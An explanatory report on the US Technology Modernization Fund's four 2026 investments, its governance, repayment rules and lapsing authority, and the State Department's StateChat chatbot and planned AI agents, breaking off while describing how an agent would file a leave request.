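# The US Technology Modernization Fund's $83 million for AI agents, environmental reviews, payroll and airline complaints (2026)

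## The four investments and the fund behind them

The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) is a US government fund that pays for federal agencies' technology projects. Agencies are expected to repay the money in full or in part. On 30 September 2026, the fund listed four new investments on its website, totaling about $83.4 million. Two are for the Department of Agriculture, and the departments of State and Transportation have one each. Will (2026) reported the additions in *New TMF investments*, published on 2 October by FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology.

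| Project | Agency | Amount | Share of total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Agriculture (National Finance Center) | $52.3 million | 63% | Replace an outdated payroll system with a cloud-based platform |
| AI agents | State | $17.3 million | 21% | Streamline the help desk, assist research and scenario planning, let employees build their own agents |
| Environmental reviews | Agriculture | $10 million | 12% | Merge 10 review systems into one and use AI to find applications eligible for the fastest review |
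| Airline complaints | Transportation | $3.8 million | 5% | Categorize complaints, detect duplicates, extract public records faster |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

FedScoop's headline mentioned agentic AI and fast environmental reviews but included payroll only under "and more", although the payroll replacement is the largest of the four investments. It costs three times as much as the State Department's agents, which account for about a fifth of the $83.4 million total. The Agriculture Department's two projects together get about three quarters.

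How much of this money is for AI depends on what one counts. State's agents alone come to $17.3 million. Adding the two smaller projects, which both use AI to sort incoming paperwork, brings the figure to $31.1 million. Counting payroll as well brings it to the full $83.4 million, and there is some reason to do so, since the fund describes the new payroll system as "a cloud-based platform built around artificial intelligence and automation". But the fund's reasons for replacing the old system have little to do with AI. It says that system could fail or be compromised by a cyberattack, and that fewer and fewer programmers know how to maintain it.

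Two of the four "new" investments extend work that the fund had already backed. The State project builds on an earlier $18.2 million TMF investment in the department's AI tools, and the Transportation project adds AI to a complaint system that the fund has supported since 2023. By the time the fund listed the State project, more than half of the money had already gone out. Will presents the four as a response to a call for AI and permitting proposals that Jessie Posilkin, the fund's acting director, issued over the summer. But in its AI call, the Technology Modernization Fund (2026) gave agencies until 24 July to submit short first proposals for a possible announcement by 30 September. The State project was probably well advanced before the call went out, because it started in July.

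### Generative AI and agentic AI

Generative AI produces text or other content in answer to a request. For example, a diplomat might ask a chatbot to turn two pages of meeting notes into a cable, the formal written report that embassies send home, then correct the draft and send it. State Department staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, the Technology Modernization Fund's case study of the earlier investment.

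Agentic AI carries out a task in several steps by using other software, rather than only answering questions, and a single program of this kind is called an AI agent. Briefly's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks*, a news aggregator's summary, gives an example from the department's chief information officer (CIO). A chatbot can tell an employee how much leave they have left. The CIO wanted the software to file the leave slip as well, which "is in a different system". The agent therefore has to find the balance in one system, open a second, fill in the dates and submit the form. A mistake in the form matters more than one in an unsent draft, because a leave slip with the wrong dates is already in the system.

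The line between the two is not sharp. A chatbot that searches a staff manual before it answers is already using another piece of software. In its July call, the Technology Modernization Fund referred to commercial products with "increased autonomy for AI to perform tasks on behalf of a human operator", and "increased" seems right because autonomy comes in degrees. State's is the only one of the four projects that the fund calls agentic. The fund says the AI in the airline project sorts complaints and a person reviews each automated decision. State has promised the same review for its agents, which may make many more decisions.

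The leave slip also shows why a fund for replacing old computers should invest in agents. An agent can only work through the systems an agency already has. If those systems cannot exchange data, or accept instructions only from a person at a keyboard, the agent cannot get past the first step. In its call, the fund says that many agencies hold data in a form from which modern tools cannot extract reliable, traceable results, and that their software for case management, payments and similar work is not ready for agents. According to the fund, State had a similar problem after the earlier investment, which gave employees generative AI but no way to connect the separate systems they use.

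### Legacy systems and what they cost

A legacy system is an outdated computer system that an agency still depends on. Its maker may no longer support the hardware or software, and its security holes may be too difficult or expensive to close. *Our investments*, the Technology Modernization Fund's list of its projects, describes one at Customs and Border Protection, the agency that collects import duties. The agency was using a 30-year-old collections program on its last mainframe, a large central computer of an older type. Staff posted deferred tax bills by hand and stuffed envelopes for the mail. A $15 million investment from the fund, begun in 2020, paid for a replacement that posts the bills automatically, and the agency then shut the mainframe down.

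Some agencies' problems come from having too many separate systems rather than old ones. The Energy Department once ran 64 email systems for about 184,000 addresses, and 45 of those systems were on its own premises. Each was ordinary, but the department had to maintain and defend them all, and an attacker could get in through any one of them. The Agriculture Department's ten systems for environmental reviews look like a smaller case of the same problem.

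The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the fund in July. According to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. The fund gives nearly the same numbers on its website to explain why it exists.

With 80% going to existing systems, roughly $20 billion a year is left for everything new across the whole government. The 80% is not a measure of what obsolescence costs, because even a brand-new system costs money to run, and GAO says only that many of the existing systems are legacy systems.

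Annual budgets make old systems even harder to replace. Congress funds most agencies one year at a time, but replacing a large system takes several years, and for much of that time the agency has to pay for both the old system and the new one. In a tight year, an agency can delay the replacement without anyone outside noticing, but it has to keep running payroll, so the old system stays in use year after year. According to the fund's case study of the State Department, the work may also combine secure infrastructure, rules for use and training for a worldwide staff, which rarely fits one agency's budget cycle.

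The TMF is meant to get around this. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Modernizing Government Technology Reform Act* (2024), a report on a bill to renew the fund, describes it as a revolving fund outside the traditional budget cycle: agencies repay what they receive, and the repayments finance later projects. The law also lets an agency keep the money until it has spent it, so a project does not lose its funding when a fiscal year ends.

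The Technology Modernization Fund says 13% of large government software projects succeed, and it blames a habit of leaving systems untouched for years and then overhauling them in one costly and risky effort. If that figure is roughly right, more money alone would mostly fund more failures. The fund therefore pays in installments as projects reach milestones, and offers technical advice along the way.

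### The 2017 law and the bodies that run the fund

Congress created the fund through the Modernizing Government Technology Act, which became law on 12 December 2017 as part of the annual defense bill. Two months later, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, told agencies how to apply. *Implementation of the Modernizing Government Technology Act* (Mulvaney, 2018) explained that the law allowed Congress to put up to $250 million into the fund in each of fiscal years 2018 and 2019. The law also let the larger agencies set up their own technology funds. The fund's first projects began to receive money in June 2018.

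Most of the fund's money came later, from the American Rescue Plan Act, a pandemic relief law that gave it $1 billion in March 2021. GAO puts the net total that Congress appropriated from 2018 through 2025 at just over $1 billion.

Three bodies share the work:

- OMB issues the rules for the fund and takes part in reviewing proposals.
- The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing and property, administers the fund. An office within GSA helps agencies write their proposals and keeps watch on the projects afterwards. It cost about $21.2 million to run from October 2018 through December 2024.
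- The Technology Modernization Board evaluates the proposals, recommends which ones to fund and monitors their progress.

Accounts differ slightly on who decides which proposals get funded. Reporters usually write that the Board does, and GAO lists approving proposals among the Board's duties. By law, the Board recommends and the head of GSA awards the money. But the head of GSA must use the fund in accordance with the Board's recommendations, so in practice the Board's view matters most to applicants.

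OMB has more influence over that view than the division of labor suggests, because it holds or fills five of the Board's seven seats. Under the structure Mulvaney set out, the federal CIO, who works within OMB, chairs the Board. GSA and the Department of Homeland Security each have a seat. The director of OMB appoints the other four members from among federal employees with expertise in fields such as software development, finance, cybersecurity and purchasing.

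The Board had no chair in the weeks before the September announcement. Greg Barbaccia, the federal CIO, left the government at the end of August, as Will reported in *TMF adds new board members from DOJ, EPA, GSA, OMB* (2026), and on 8 September it was still unclear who would fill the seat in the interim. Carter Farmer, the CIO of the Environmental Protection Agency, had just joined the Board as a full voting member, and by 2 October he was also the pick for the next federal CIO. Three other officials joined as alternates, who vote only when the Board would otherwise lack a quorum.

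### How large the fund is

By June 2025 the fund had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 unclassified projects at 40 agencies and offices, according to GAO. The average was about $15 million per project, so the payroll replacement is more than three times the average size and the airline project is about a quarter of the average. The fund's project list also shows $52 million in classified investments, without details. Of the 68 unclassified projects, 37 expected no cost savings and had other purposes, such as better security. Among the projects that did expect savings, GAO found little saved so far.

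The fund's investments over its first seven years total about 1% of what the government spends on technology in one year, and the four new projects total less than a tenth of 1%. At that scale the TMF cannot replace the government's old systems, and OMB does not seem to have thought it would. Mulvaney expected it to serve as a "testbed" for projects and procedures that agencies would then continue with their ordinary budgets. On that view, the four projects should be judged by whether other agencies could copy them. The payroll and environmental review projects look promising because each already serves several agencies or several parts of one.

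When GAO published its audit in July, the fund's legal authority to start new projects was due to expire at the end of September 2026. A stopgap spending bill has since extended that authority to 11 December. DiMolfetta (2026) covered the bill on 1 September in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. Posilkin had said that the TMF had $200 million to spend before its authority expired. If the four investments came out of that sum, they used about two fifths of it. Posilkin also expected the fund to have $200 million next year without new money from Congress, largely from agencies' repayments, but the fund could not put that money into new projects without a further extension.

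## How the fund chooses projects, pays them and is repaid

An agency can expect its first funds seven to eight months after it submits an initial proposal, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Agency & project fit*, a web page for prospective applicants. In that time, the Board votes twice, OMB's budget staff review the repayment plan, and the agency signs an agreement to repay the money.

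### From an idea to a vote

Agencies can approach the fund at any time of year. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Our process* describes the first step: the agency fills in a form about its idea, and staff from the fund's office at GSA discuss it and suggest when to apply. The agency then submits an initial proposal. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Initial Project Proposal Template* (2024) allowed six pages in 10-point type and called for plain language. The agency also had to name three sponsors: a project sponsor, its CIO and its chief financial officer. The fund's office and OMB review the proposal, and the Board votes on whether the agency may prepare a full one. The fund estimates that all this takes 6 to 16 weeks.

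The full proposal takes another 18 to 20 weeks. The agency's team attends workshops, breaks the project into milestones and draws up a financial plan. The team rehearses its pitch with help from the fund's staff, then presents the project to the Board, which votes on whether to fund it.

The Technology Modernization Fund's *Funding & repayment* (2025) lists the Board's questions, so applicants can prepare for them. Two of them are whether other agencies would suffer if the current system failed and whether it depends on skills that fewer and fewer people have. The payroll project has strong answers to both, since the old system serves several agencies and programmers who know it are getting scarce. Those answers don't show whether the team can build a replacement, so the Board also asks whether the team has done anything similar before and whether its members will work on the project full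 time.

The strictest checks are on repayment. Under the same rules, the agency's finance office must agree to the estimates of costs and savings, and OMB's budget staff then review the repayment plan before the Board's final vote. The agency must name the Treasury accounts it will pay from and any cuts that will free up the money, and it may not plan to repay the fund by asking for a bigger budget. OMB's budget staff must agree again before any money is transferred.

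OMB is therefore involved in almost every step, in addition to holding or filling five Board seats. Some of this involvement is justified, because OMB oversees agencies' budget requests and its staff are well placed to judge whether an agency will have $3 million to spare in 2029. But OMB's involvement also means that a project the White House dislikes has little chance, however sound it is.

Will (2026), in *TMF wants to ‘experiment’ with its own AI model*, reported that the fund's office had a team of only eight in August. The team helps agencies write proposals and later monitors the projects, dozens of which are still active. Posilkin has thought about building an AI model from all the proposals the fund has received and their outcomes. That might help such a small team, but the fund has financed only about 70 projects, and the results of most won't be known for years.

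### The two calls of July 2026

In July the Technology Modernization Fund's *2026 Call for Proposals* (2026) invited agencies to apply for help with AI adoption and with permitting technology, the software that agencies use to review permit applications. It described both as priorities of the president and added that other ideas remained welcome. Agencies that submitted an initial proposal under either call by 24 July could hope to be selected and announced by 30 September. At the time, the fund's authority to start new projects was due to expire that same day, which probably explains the short timetable.

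The AI call had three tracks, named Prepare, Pilot and Produce. Prepare was for getting data and infrastructure ready, for example by building software that translates an old database into a form AI tools can use. Pilot let agencies experiment with new tools, using either synthetic data or real data in a sandbox (a closed test environment). Produce was for tools that go into daily use across an agency.

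Under Produce, the Technology Modernization Fund envisaged generative AI in live work only if the work was "airgapped or low-risk". Airgapped systems have no connection to outside networks. The fund's examples were routing tasks, managing cases and writing documentation. Sorting airline complaints fits that description well, particularly if a person checks the result. Whether the State Department's agents fit depends on what the department lets them do. Looking up a leave balance is low-risk, but changing records in several systems may not be.

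The call for permitting projects was narrower and required each agency to show that its project would advance the technology plan it had already drawn up under the administration's wider permitting program. OMB coordinated the reviews with the White House's Council on Environmental Quality and the Federal Permitting Improvement Steering Council. Because an agency might be getting permitting money from several sources, the fund asked applicants to list their other funding and, where a project drew on more than one source, to show which source paid for which activity.

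The fund said it wanted permitting projects that "often struggle to secure funding and/or leadership buy-in", but a project without its leaders' support would have trouble reaching a vote. The 2024 form required the agency's CIO and chief financial officer as sponsors, and the Board's list of questions includes whether agency leaders have approved the project.

In both calls, subject experts vetted the initial proposals before the Board considered them. Only the permitting call mentioned repayment, saying that the most competitive proposals would prioritize repaying the fund in full. However, the fund generally advises applicants that a higher repayment rate makes any proposal more competitive.

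### Whether the four awards answer the calls

FedScoop presented the four awards as a response to these calls, and the projects mostly fit them. The permitting call was for new core systems that combine the strengths of several older ones, and the Agriculture Department is merging ten environmental review systems into one. The State and Transportation projects both fall within the AI call. The payroll project is harder to place because it could qualify as an AI project that retires a legacy system, but could just as well have been submitted under "other ideas".

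The fund normally allows 18 to 20 weeks for the full proposal alone, but there are just under ten weeks between 24 July and 30 September. Even an agency that applied on 1 July would have had only 13 weeks. So either the fund shortened its usual process by a third or more, or it had been working on some of these projects before the calls went out.

Both explanations are possible for the Agriculture and Transportation projects. The fund had asked for "shovel-ready" projects and clearly meant to move fast. Posilkin said on 27 August, five weeks after the deadline, that the Board was making its decisions "right now". She also described the new projects as "pretty consistent" with earlier work and said others were in the pipeline.

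State's award almost certainly did not result from the July call for proposals, because work on the project had already started that month. On the fund's usual timetable, a project that gets its first money in July began with an initial proposal the previous November or December. The review may have gone faster because State was building on an earlier investment. Even so, a proposal written in response to the call seems very unlikely to have passed two Board votes and two OMB reviews before the end of July. More likely, the fund already knew of State's project when it wrote the call and asked other agencies for something similar.

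The Board's membership was changing while it made these decisions. Barbaccia left within days of Posilkin's remark. Will identified the three new alternates as Nikki Collier, the Justice Department's CIO; Thomas Flagg, the deputy federal CIO at OMB; and Jeffrey Post, a senior adviser at GSA. Flagg was the obvious person to fill in as chair, but nobody had confirmed that he would. Members serve one-year terms, renewable up to four times, so the Board that oversees a project in its third or fourth year may include few of the people who approved it.

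### The agreement and the installments

After the Board's vote, GSA and the agency sign a written agreement and notify Congress. The agreement gives the amount and purpose of the award, the schedule for paying it out and repaying it, a reliable estimate of any savings, and how GSA and the Board will oversee the work. Where it applies, the agreement also includes a plan for buying what the project needs, with open competition as far as practicable. GAO looked at 177 contract actions on TMF projects between March 2023 and June 2025 and found that competitive ones accounted for 96% of the money.

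The Board commits a total award, and GSA transfers it to the agency in installments as the project reaches measurable milestones, normally within two years of the first transfer. At each meeting after the first transfer, the Board votes whether to release further installments. If a project is in trouble, the Board can recommend changes to the agreement or ask GSA to hold back the next installment.

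The Board can withhold only money it has not yet transferred. The rules discourage agencies from leaving a disproportionate share of the transfers until late in the two years, but not from taking too much early. The State Department received more than half of its $17.3 million within three months of starting. If its AI agents turn out badly in the second year, the Board can withhold less than $8.7 million, and probably much less by then.

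Installments also cause a legal problem for some contracts. Federal law distinguishes between services that an agency can use bit by bit, such as a help desk, and work that is useful only when finished, such as a new system delivered as a whole. For the second kind, an agency generally must have the full price in hand when it signs the contract. The fund's rules therefore forbid agencies to pay for such a contract out of successive installments unless they have separate legal authority. In practice, this pushes agencies to buy in smaller pieces that are each useful by themselves, which the fund also wants them to do.

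### How the repayment rules changed

Under the fund's original 2018 guidelines, agencies had to repay everything they received, plus a fee, within five years unless OMB approved a longer schedule. They owed the money whether or not the project saved anything.

The 2018 rule suited projects that replaced an expensive old system with a cheaper one, but it worked poorly for security projects. Fixing a security weakness makes an agency safer but does not lower its bills, so the agency had to find the full cost elsewhere in its budget. According to FedScoop's *Watchdog greenlights partial repayment for TMF projects* (2022), officials on the Board argued that the rule had discouraged some agencies from applying.

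When Congress added $1 billion in 2021, OMB and GSA loosened the repayment terms. They introduced three levels of repayment, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Projects that would save enough to cover their cost still had to repay in full. Those with some savings could repay in part, and urgent work that was unlikely to save money, such as critical cybersecurity improvements, qualified for "minimal repayment". GSA also stopped charging the fee.

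The law requires agencies to reimburse the fund, but it was unclear whether they had to repay the full amount. In July 2022, GAO's lawyers decided that OMB and GSA could accept partial repayment but could not waive repayment entirely.

GSA has tightened the repayment terms twice since then. In February 2024 it set a minimum of 50% for new investments, with exceptions only if both GSA and OMB agreed. In May 2025 it said it would prioritize full repayment. However, GSA's *TMF Strengthens Longevity Through Enhanced Repayment Model* calls for full repayment only "whenever possible", and Nextgov's *GSA pushes full repayment for the Technology Modernization Fund* (2025) concluded that partial repayment was still available. The May 2025 rules reserve partial repayment mainly for urgent security and modernization work whose savings the agency could not easily collect.

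An award the size of State's would have owed very different amounts under these rules:

| Rules from | Share to repay | Owed on $17.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | All, plus a fee | $17.3 million plus the fee |
| 2021 | All, part or a minimal share, depending on the project | Anything above zero |
| February 2024 | At least half, barring exceptions | $8.65 million or more |
| May 2025 | All, whenever possible | $17.3 million, or less if GSA and OMB agree |

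The fund's method of paying out money did not change while agencies were choosing between these levels. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Funding repayment* (2024) required transfers in increments tied to milestones, in the same words as the 2025 version.

How long the fund lasts depends heavily on the share that agencies repay. If agencies repay a share *r* of every dollar and the fund reinvests it, each dollar eventually pays for 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) dollars of projects. That is $2 at the 50% minimum, $5 at 80% and $10 at 90%. The money lasts indefinitely only at 100%. Barbaccia said that the 2025 policy "transforms a finite appropriation to an enduring fixture", but by this arithmetic that is true only if nearly every agency repays in full. Even then, inflation would erode the fund, and its office costs about $3.4 million a year to run.

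### What repayment means for an agency

Under the standard terms, State would repay its $17.3 million in full, in equal annual payments, within five years of the first transfer. If that transfer came in July 2026, State would owe five payments of about $3.5 million each, the first due by July 2027 and the last by July 2031. In practice, each installment of funding has its own repayment schedule, so the first payment would be somewhat smaller and later ones larger.

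State would owe those payments whether or not the agents saved it any money. The agents are mostly expected to save time. If an agent spares each employee an hour a month, the department gains staff time, but its payroll stays the same. To repay GSA from the savings, it would have to spend less on staff or contractors. Otherwise it must find $3.5 million a year elsewhere in its technology budget.

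By default, an agency repays the fund from its existing budget. The fund's rules suggest finding the money by cutting contracts, shutting down old systems or deferring low-priority maintenance. Deferring maintenance is a strange thing to recommend, since agencies have so many legacy systems partly because they put off maintaining them. An agency that does so to repay the fund may return in a few years with another proposal.

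Payroll suits a loan better, since the Agriculture Department can stop paying for the old system once the new one works. Repaying $52.3 million on the same terms would take about $10.5 million a year. The department may also be able to share that cost. Under the fund's rules, an agency with its own legal authority to charge others can act as a "managing partner", which takes the money, builds a common system and charges the agencies that use it. The managing partner owes the fund the full agreed amount even if its customers pay late or leave.

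The rules are vaguer about what happens if an agency does not pay. GSA and the head of the agency first try to settle the matter themselves. If they cannot, they notify the director of OMB, who mediates. The general rules impose no fine or interest, but OMB's influence over the agency's next budget is probably a stronger threat than either would be.

### An authority that keeps running out

The fund needs legal authority as well as money to start a project. That authority lapsed on 12 December 2025. Evan Swarztrauber of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote in *To fix federal IT, we need the Technology Modernization Fund* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the lapse tied up as much as $200 million.

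Congress revived the fund in a spending law early in 2026. Compliance Alliance's summary of the law lists the fund among several expiring programs that Congress extended, next to flood insurance and grain standards. Swarztrauber was still calling for renewal on 10 January, and the same law funded the Department of Homeland Security only until 13 February, so the lapse must have lasted at least four weeks and less than nine. It may have delayed investment for longer than that. In the summer, Posilkin was still speaking of $200 million to spend, which suggests that the fund made few new investments in the months after the renewal, though repayments could also have added to the balance.

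The new deadline was 30 September, which Congress then moved to 11 December in a stopgap spending bill. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August, the House passed it by 370 to 48 on 1 September, and the president signed it the next day. Because the bill funded the whole government, the votes are little guide to members' views of the fund. A single sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changes the date in the 2017 law from "September 30, 2026" to "December 11, 2026", without adding money. According to the committee's *Division A*, a staff summary of the bill, the purpose was to let the fund go on investing what it already had.

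A lapse stops new investments, but agencies that already have the money must still repay it because they signed legally binding agreements to do so. The fund would keep collecting repayments but could not lend them out again. GAO's audits would also end, because the law requires them only while the fund continues. That would be a loss, since most of the savings agencies have promised are due in 2027 or later.

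On 8 December 2026, three days before the latest deadline, the House Appropriations Committee released another stopgap funding bill. The committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) presented it as a way to avoid one huge spending bill at the end of the year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would continue most government funding until 19 March 2027. The fund's deadline is set in the 2017 law, so the stopgap would not extend it automatically. Congress moved that deadline in September through a separate section of that month's bill, and the fund needs another such section to keep starting projects after 11 December.

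Short extensions mainly help projects that are already close to a vote. The September stopgap gave the fund ten more weeks, and another until 19 March would add 14. An agency that starts from nothing needs seven or eight months, so its staff would have to work on a full proposal without knowing whether the Board will still have the power to approve it. Posilkin called the past year "tumultuous" but also said that agencies' interest in the fund was tremendous.

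### The reform bill and its opponents

The Modernizing Government Technology Reform Act would renew the fund for longer. It has sponsors from both parties in both chambers: Senators Jerry Moran and Gary Peters (S.3306), and Representatives Nancy Mace and Shontel Brown (H.R.2985). Moran introduced the Senate version on 2 December 2025, ten days before the lapse. A Senate committee had already reported on a renewal bill in 2024.

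The bill would renew the fund and change how it works. According to congress.wiki, a site that summarizes legislation, the Senate version would require agencies to repay enough to keep the fund solvent until its closing date. The fund could suspend or end support for an agency that had submitted fraudulent or misleading information. It could also pay for a wider range of services, but not for projects that Congress had already denied or restricted.

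The solvency rule is less demanding than GSA's current policy. A fund needs almost full repayment to last forever, as the sum above shows, but it can afford to lose some money if it has a closing date. The bill would therefore leave room for security projects that cannot repay in full.

Supporters of the bill mostly cite the cost of old systems. Six organizations did so in July in the Federation of American Scientists' *Pass S.3306/H.R.2985*, which also points out that the Trump administration wants the fund to continue. Swarztrauber, whose think tank's advocacy arm signed the statement, adds that 80% of the fund's projects succeed, compared with 13% of large government projects done in the traditional way. He attributes both figures to OMB. The comparison makes the fund look better than it should, because its average project costs about $15 million and small projects fail less often than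 large ones, whoever pays for them. A fairer test would compare the fund's projects with others of the same size.

A stronger argument is that renewing the fund for several years would end the uncertainty caused by short extensions and would need no new money. Posilkin said in August that bills under discussion could extend the fund "to 2032 and beyond".

Lawmakers have often hesitated to put money into the fund, Nextgov reported in 2025, and the reform bill suggests two reasons. Its ban on projects that Congress has already refused implies a fear that agencies will use the fund to get around Congress. Its solvency rule addresses the worry that loose repayment terms will drain the fund.

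The first of these worries has some force. Congress normally decides each year what an agency may spend on technology. With the fund, OMB and the Board choose the project, and Congress receives notice of each award but does not vote on it. The agency then repays the fund from money that Congress later gives it for technology in general. If State repays $3.5 million a year until 2031, that money will come out of budgets that future Congresses pass. The fund's supporters could reply that it is meant to be independent of these yearly decisions, because projects that take several years do badly when their money is in doubt every autumn.

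The solvency worry was stronger in 2021, when some projects could repay very little, than it is under the present rules. Neither worry is a good reason to let the fund's authority lapse while it still has money. A lawmaker who distrusts the fund can refuse to add to it but still let it invest what agencies have repaid, which is in effect what Congress did in September.

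## The State Department's $17.3 million for AI agents

The State Department's agents build on StateChat, an internal chatbot the department launched in 2024 with help from the fund's earlier $18.2 million. Employees use it to translate, summarize and draft documents, and to look up rules in the Foreign Affairs Manual, the department's book of policies and procedures. Kelly Fletcher, the department's CIO, gave the example of an employee who has to take a cat to Conakry, the capital of Guinea. StateChat finds the relevant passages, and the employee can open the originals or ask for a summary, as Alms (2025) reported in *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks*, an article for Government Executive. The department also planned to use StateChat to help choose the officers who sit on its promotion panels, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using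 AI* (2025).

### How StateChat grew

The first version of StateChat allowed each user one conversation, deleted it after 24 hours and took hours to process an uploaded document, according to a ChatGPT-compiled version of the State Department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026). It also had no connection to the department's other systems, and its roughly 150 testers soon showed how much they needed one. Five months of wider testing brought in 8,000 users. By September 2025, 45,000 to 50,000 of the department's 80,000 employees were using it, and by June 2026 the number had passed 62,000.

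The department also spent about a year getting StateChat authorized at the "High" level under the federal law on information security. Employees can therefore use it on sensitive but unclassified material, such as many cables and internal reports. This access also makes agents riskier, because an agent on the platform may be able to read and act on documents that a foreign government would like to see.

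The fund says StateChat has reached "62,000 employees at 98% adoption across global posts". Those employees are a little over three quarters of the department's workforce. Amy Ritualo, the acting chief data and AI officer, explained in FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026) that the 98% is the share of the department's 270 missions and posts where people use the tool.

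### How many hours StateChat saves

The Technology Modernization Fund gives three figures for the time that StateChat saves. They look very different when spread over all 62,000 users:

| Reported saving | Total hours a week | Minutes a week per user |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours a week per user | 124,000 | 120 |
| Nearly 2 million hours in 2026 | about 38,000 | about 37 |
| 20,000 hours a week "across top use cases" | 20,000 | about 19 |

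The two-hour average can't apply to all 62,000 people the fund counts as users, because they would then save about 6.4 million hours a year, more than three times the fund's projection. More likely, many of the 62,000 tried StateChat and seldom went back, and the average describes regular users. About 19,000 people saving two hours a week would produce the projected 2 million hours a year. The 20,000 hours a week could be the time saved on the most common tasks. But the fund doesn't explain how the figures fit together, so this is only a guess.

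The weekly total is also fairly old. By August 2025, a department official named Silson had told FedScoop that StateChat was saving 20,000 to 30,000 hours a week. The number of users has since grown by about a third, but the fund's figure is at the bottom of Silson's range.

At least some of these numbers probably come from a survey that the department ran from 26 August to 26 September 2025, which Smith (2026) describes in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*. About 3,700 employees began the survey and 2,706 gave usable answers. Among regular users, 90% reported saving time. The survey also found that 96% would recommend the tool, the same percentage that the fund cites. The average saving was 1.6 hours per week *per task*, so someone who used StateChat for three tasks might have reported nearly five hours in all. It is unclear how the department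 got from these answers to two hours per person.

Employees chose whether to take the survey, and the department said that statistical inference from the results was not appropriate, meaning that they should not be used to estimate savings for the whole staff. About 5% or 6% of users at the time responded, and people who like a tool are more likely to answer questions about it. Respondents also had to guess how long each task would have taken without StateChat. If the projection of nearly 2 million hours is based on this survey, it relies on the kind of inference that the department warned against.

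Other agencies' figures are also a reason for caution. The CDC, the federal public health agency, estimates that its chatbot has saved 41,460 staff hours, with more than 10,000 users. StateChat has about six times as many users but would save that many hours in roughly two weeks. A gap this large probably reflects different ways of counting, though StateChat may also be more useful. GSA evaluated its own chatbot using five weeks of usage logs, a survey and six interviews. Similar logs from State couldn't measure time saved, but they would show how many of its 62,000 users come back every week, which would clear up much of the confusion.

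StateChat very probably still saves a good deal of time. Even 20,000 hours a week equals the work of about 500 full-time employees. The regular users who reported no savings cited poor answers, time spent checking them, and weak connections to the systems they already use. The next project's agents are meant to fix those connections, but they may well add to the time spent checking.

### The models behind StateChat

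StateChat depends on models from outside companies, and the department can lose access to one at short notice. Until early 2026, it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 27 February, President Trump directed agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department then switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). The new model's training data ended in May 2024, about a year earlier than the old one's, so it has no information about the 2024 presidential election result unless someone gives it newer documents or lets it search for them.

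Neither the department nor the fund appears to have named the model or the main contractor for the new agents. The fund says only that its investments will use commercial products. GPT-4.1 would be a poor choice, since it came out in April 2025 and newer models are much better at multi-step tasks.

### What the new project adds

The new agents will support the help desk, research and scenario planning, and employees will also build some of their own. The help desk is probably the easiest place to start. Typical requests, such as resetting a password or restoring access to a shared folder, are short and frequent, and it is usually clear whether the fix worked. But attackers sometimes pose as employees to get a password reset, so an agent that can reset passwords needs a reliable way to verify who is asking.

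Research and scenario planning will be harder to judge. An agent might collect embassy reports on a coming election, outline several possible results and list what each would mean for an American aid program. There is no single correct version of such an analysis, and a missing scenario is much harder to notice than a failed password reset. Ritualo said that agents could stress-test policies but that the department would not let them make foreign policy decisions. That limit is sensible, but an agent can still influence those decisions by choosing which reports an official reads.

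According to Will, the fund expects the finished project to save the help desk and the department's policy teams more than 100,000 hours a year. It expects the time saved to be worth about $15 million in the first year and $20 million in the next, much more per hour than it assumes for StateChat. It is unclear whether the "first year" begins with the first payment in July 2026 or when the agents are fully in use.

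A hundred thousand hours is the work of about 50 full-time employees. It is a twentieth of what the fund projects StateChat will save in 2026, although the two investments cost about the same. The estimate may be lower because it covers only two groups of staff and leaves out everyone else who would wait less for help. The fund may also have been more careful this time. If so, the agents are a much worse buy than the chatbot, unless the chatbot's savings were overstated.

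The Foreign Service Journal's *Leading from the Edge* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the department needs large projects of this kind. It argues that the most important innovation is happening close to the work, with tools the department already has. One such tool is Google's office software with a built-in AI assistant, which costs $36 a month per person before discounts, according to the journal. At that price, $17.3 million would cover about 40,000 employees for a year. This is a good argument against paying for custom software that drafts and summarizes. It is weaker against agents, because an office license doesn't connect Google's assistant to the department's leave system, and making such connections is a large part of the new project's purpose.

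### How an agent enters a leave slip

The department hasn't published the design of its agents, but most agents work in broadly the same way. A language model is linked to a program that can operate other software. The model writes a command, such as "look up this employee's leave balance". The program carries it out and returns the result as text to the model, which then writes the next command. This continues until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

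Suppose an employee asks for the week of 31 May 2027 off.

To interpret a leave request, the agent has to work out which dates the employee means and which kind of leave to use. Diplomats can have several kinds, with different rules. If the agent consults an outdated page of the manual, or guesses when it should have asked, the later steps can run without errors and still produce the wrong result.

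**Planning.** The agent decides to look up the balance, check the calendar, fill in the form and submit it. Monday 31 May is Memorial Day, a federal holiday, so the employee needs four days of leave, but an agent that overlooks the holiday will request five.

To use the leave system, the agent needs permissions. The safest option is to lend it a small part of the employee's own access, enough to read one balance and file one request. Giving it a single account that can change anyone's records is often easier, but then one error or successful attack can affect the whole department.

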